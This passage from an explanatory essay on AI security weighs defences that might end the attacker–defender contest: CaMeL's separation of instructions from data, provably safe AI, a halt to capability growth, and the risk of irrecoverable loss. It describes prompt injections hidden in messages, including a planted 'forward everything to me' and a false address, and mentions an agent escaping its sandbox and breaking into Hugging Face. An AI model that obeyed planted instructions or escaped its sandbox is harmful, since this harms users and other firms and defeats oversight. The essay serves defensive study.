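3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It records where every piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks fixed rules before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and tell him that a meeting is at three. The plan is to read the messages, extract the address, and send the note. An attacker who hides "forward everything to me" in a message fails, because the second model cannot add a step. She can still plant a false address for Bob, but a rule against sending notes to addresses from untrusted sources would stop that too.

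CaMeL separates instructions from data outside the model, much as programmers did to prevent SQL injection. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, while completing a comparable share of tasks.

This is the best candidate for a lasting defence against one kind of attack on AI systems, but its scope is narrow. The design treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a user who wants forbidden help. An attacker can still corrupt what the agent reports, for instance by planting a false figure in a page that it summarises. The approach also requires someone to write the rules, and it works poorly for open-ended requests such as "do whatever Bob's email asks", where the steps depend on untrusted text.

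Nikolaou and colleagues note that the rules apply to one action at a time. A firm may want an agent to close or pass on every security ticket it opens before it finishes, which no check on a single action can ensure. Their extension turns the plan into a simplified model of every way it could run and checks whole-run rules before the agent acts. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of a run that does so, and the first AI model tries again. Because the simplified model includes some runs that could never happen, the checker also blocks some safe plans.

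Unlike filters, restrictions of this kind may reduce a system's usefulness less as AI improves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

### Proofs in place of tests

A more ambitious proposal is to build AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that this requires a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification under the world model. The guarantee may be a proof covering every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

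They argue that tests alone cannot do this, because testers may miss failures that an opponent finds. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They take hope from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory, fewer than 0.4 per cent failed per decade, though bridges do not face an opponent who studies the theory.

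*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people could rely on a safety proof too complicated for them to understand. They would need to understand only the specification and the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and a powerful AI could find the proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, which gives the defender a computational advantage like the one in cryptography.

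The theorem of Ball and colleagues about harmful answers does not directly defeat this plan. A filter has to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, whereas a verifier can reject anything that comes without a proof. However, the verifier then also rejects every harmless action that nobody can prove safe. Their more serious challenge is that taking an action may sometimes be the only way to learn how harmful it is, in which case no world model could provide that information.

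Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the difficulty. A rule that an AI must never take an action that harms a person needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and both are hard to write. Their definition also requires the world model to include every relevant effect of the system, which is realistic for a program that moves money between accounts but much less so for a general assistant. *Provably safe systems* suggests starting where specifications are easy, as in computer security. Defenders would probably win in some small areas, like the verified core of an operating system, while the contest continued elsewhere.

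### Stopping capability growth

The remaining way to end the contest is to stop making models more capable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Such a ban would come closest to a standstill, because models would stop changing and safeguards might eventually no longer need to change.

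A halt would satisfy an assumption Garfinkel and Dafoe needed, that nobody adds new flaws while the search for existing ones continues. Developers could study the same models for years, but so could attackers. Failed attacks would then be evidence of security, as they are for AES. Open-weight models would probably catch up with closed ones, whose safeguards would then prevent very little misuse. Defenders would have to use the time to strengthen whatever the open-weight models could attack.

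Like trees in a rising forest, each developer loses out if it alone stops growing, in this case by losing customers, though all might prefer to stop together. Unlike trees, developers can sign an agreement to stop. The best objection to such an agreement is that each developer would gain by cheating, and outsiders would have to detect secret training. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that solving the technical problem of guarantees is not enough unless people implement the solution globally.

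### When the same developer makes both sides

Outsiders write jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the developer controls only the defence against them. In the contest over sandbox escapes, the developer both trains the model and builds the sandbox, whereas a host in nature does not decide how its parasites evolve.

A developer can therefore partly choose whether this contest behaves like coevolution, because it can change the contest in ways that the two-population models leave out. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, keep a monitor out of training, or delay a model until the sandbox is ready, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. It can also accidentally intensify the contest if it rewards results without checking how an agent got them.

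The developer's control is weakened because the people who decide how strong the sandbox must be also gain from releasing the model early. In the simple game above, a defender bears the whole loss $w$. If an escaped agent damages another firm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, that firm bears much of the loss, so the developer has reason to spend less on defence than the total loss would justify. Liability or outside inspection could correct this, though neither has a counterpart in biology.

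### Losses that end the contest

Every model of perpetual coevolution assumes that the side that loses a round survives to adapt. Spam fits this assumption because a user deletes the message and the filter learns from it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite many experts who think sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently end human control over the future. If these experts are right about even one kind of failure, humanity would have no chance to adapt after it.

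A steady score then means something different. If the chance of an irrecoverable loss is $p$ each year, the chance of avoiding it for $T$ years is

$$(1-p)^T$$

A filter that misses 1 per cent of spam is excellent, but a 1 per cent yearly chance of irrecoverable loss leaves a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. This is Van Valen's law applied to a single lineage, which eventually dies out even though its risk never rises. The chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero only if the yearly risks $p_1, p_2, \dots$ fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of ever suffering the loss is only about 10 per cent.

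Defenders usually learn by suffering an attack and fixing the cause, but they also cannot do this when the loss is irrecoverable. Developers must instead learn from smaller failures or from tests. OpenAI treated the July break-in as a warning. In this respect, frequent small breaches may be safer than a long period without any, provided they resemble the large breach people fear.

Not every jailbreak brings catastrophe closer, since other barriers may hold. If those barriers fail independently, jailbreaks could succeed at a steady rate while the chance of disaster stayed tiny. But safeguards built on similar models may fail together, and nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

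### Must people manage the risk for ever?

Some writers on computer security expect the contest to continue and do not find this alarming. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, regard absolute security as neither achievable nor affordable, and want systems that keep working during an attack, recover and learn from it. In Li and Liao's ransomware simulation, the game ends only when the attacker runs out of money or profitable targets, and neither seemed to happen. Li and Liao conclude that attackers may keep a financial motive however advanced the defenders' AI becomes. Both views suit losses from which a firm can recover.

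Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same premise. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he compared controlling a superintelligent AI to building a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to work without a single fatal error for as long as the system existed. His argument is strong if the yearly risk of such an error has a floor above zero, but fails if the risk can keep falling.

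In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the goal of *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He expects this to require both escaping present dangers and building lasting institutions. On this view, people would still manage the risk indefinitely, but their work would have to reduce it permanently. Patching each new model's jailbreaks may only keep the risk constant. Removing a whole kind of failure, as CaMeL tries to do for hidden instructions, lowers the risk for as long as people use the design.
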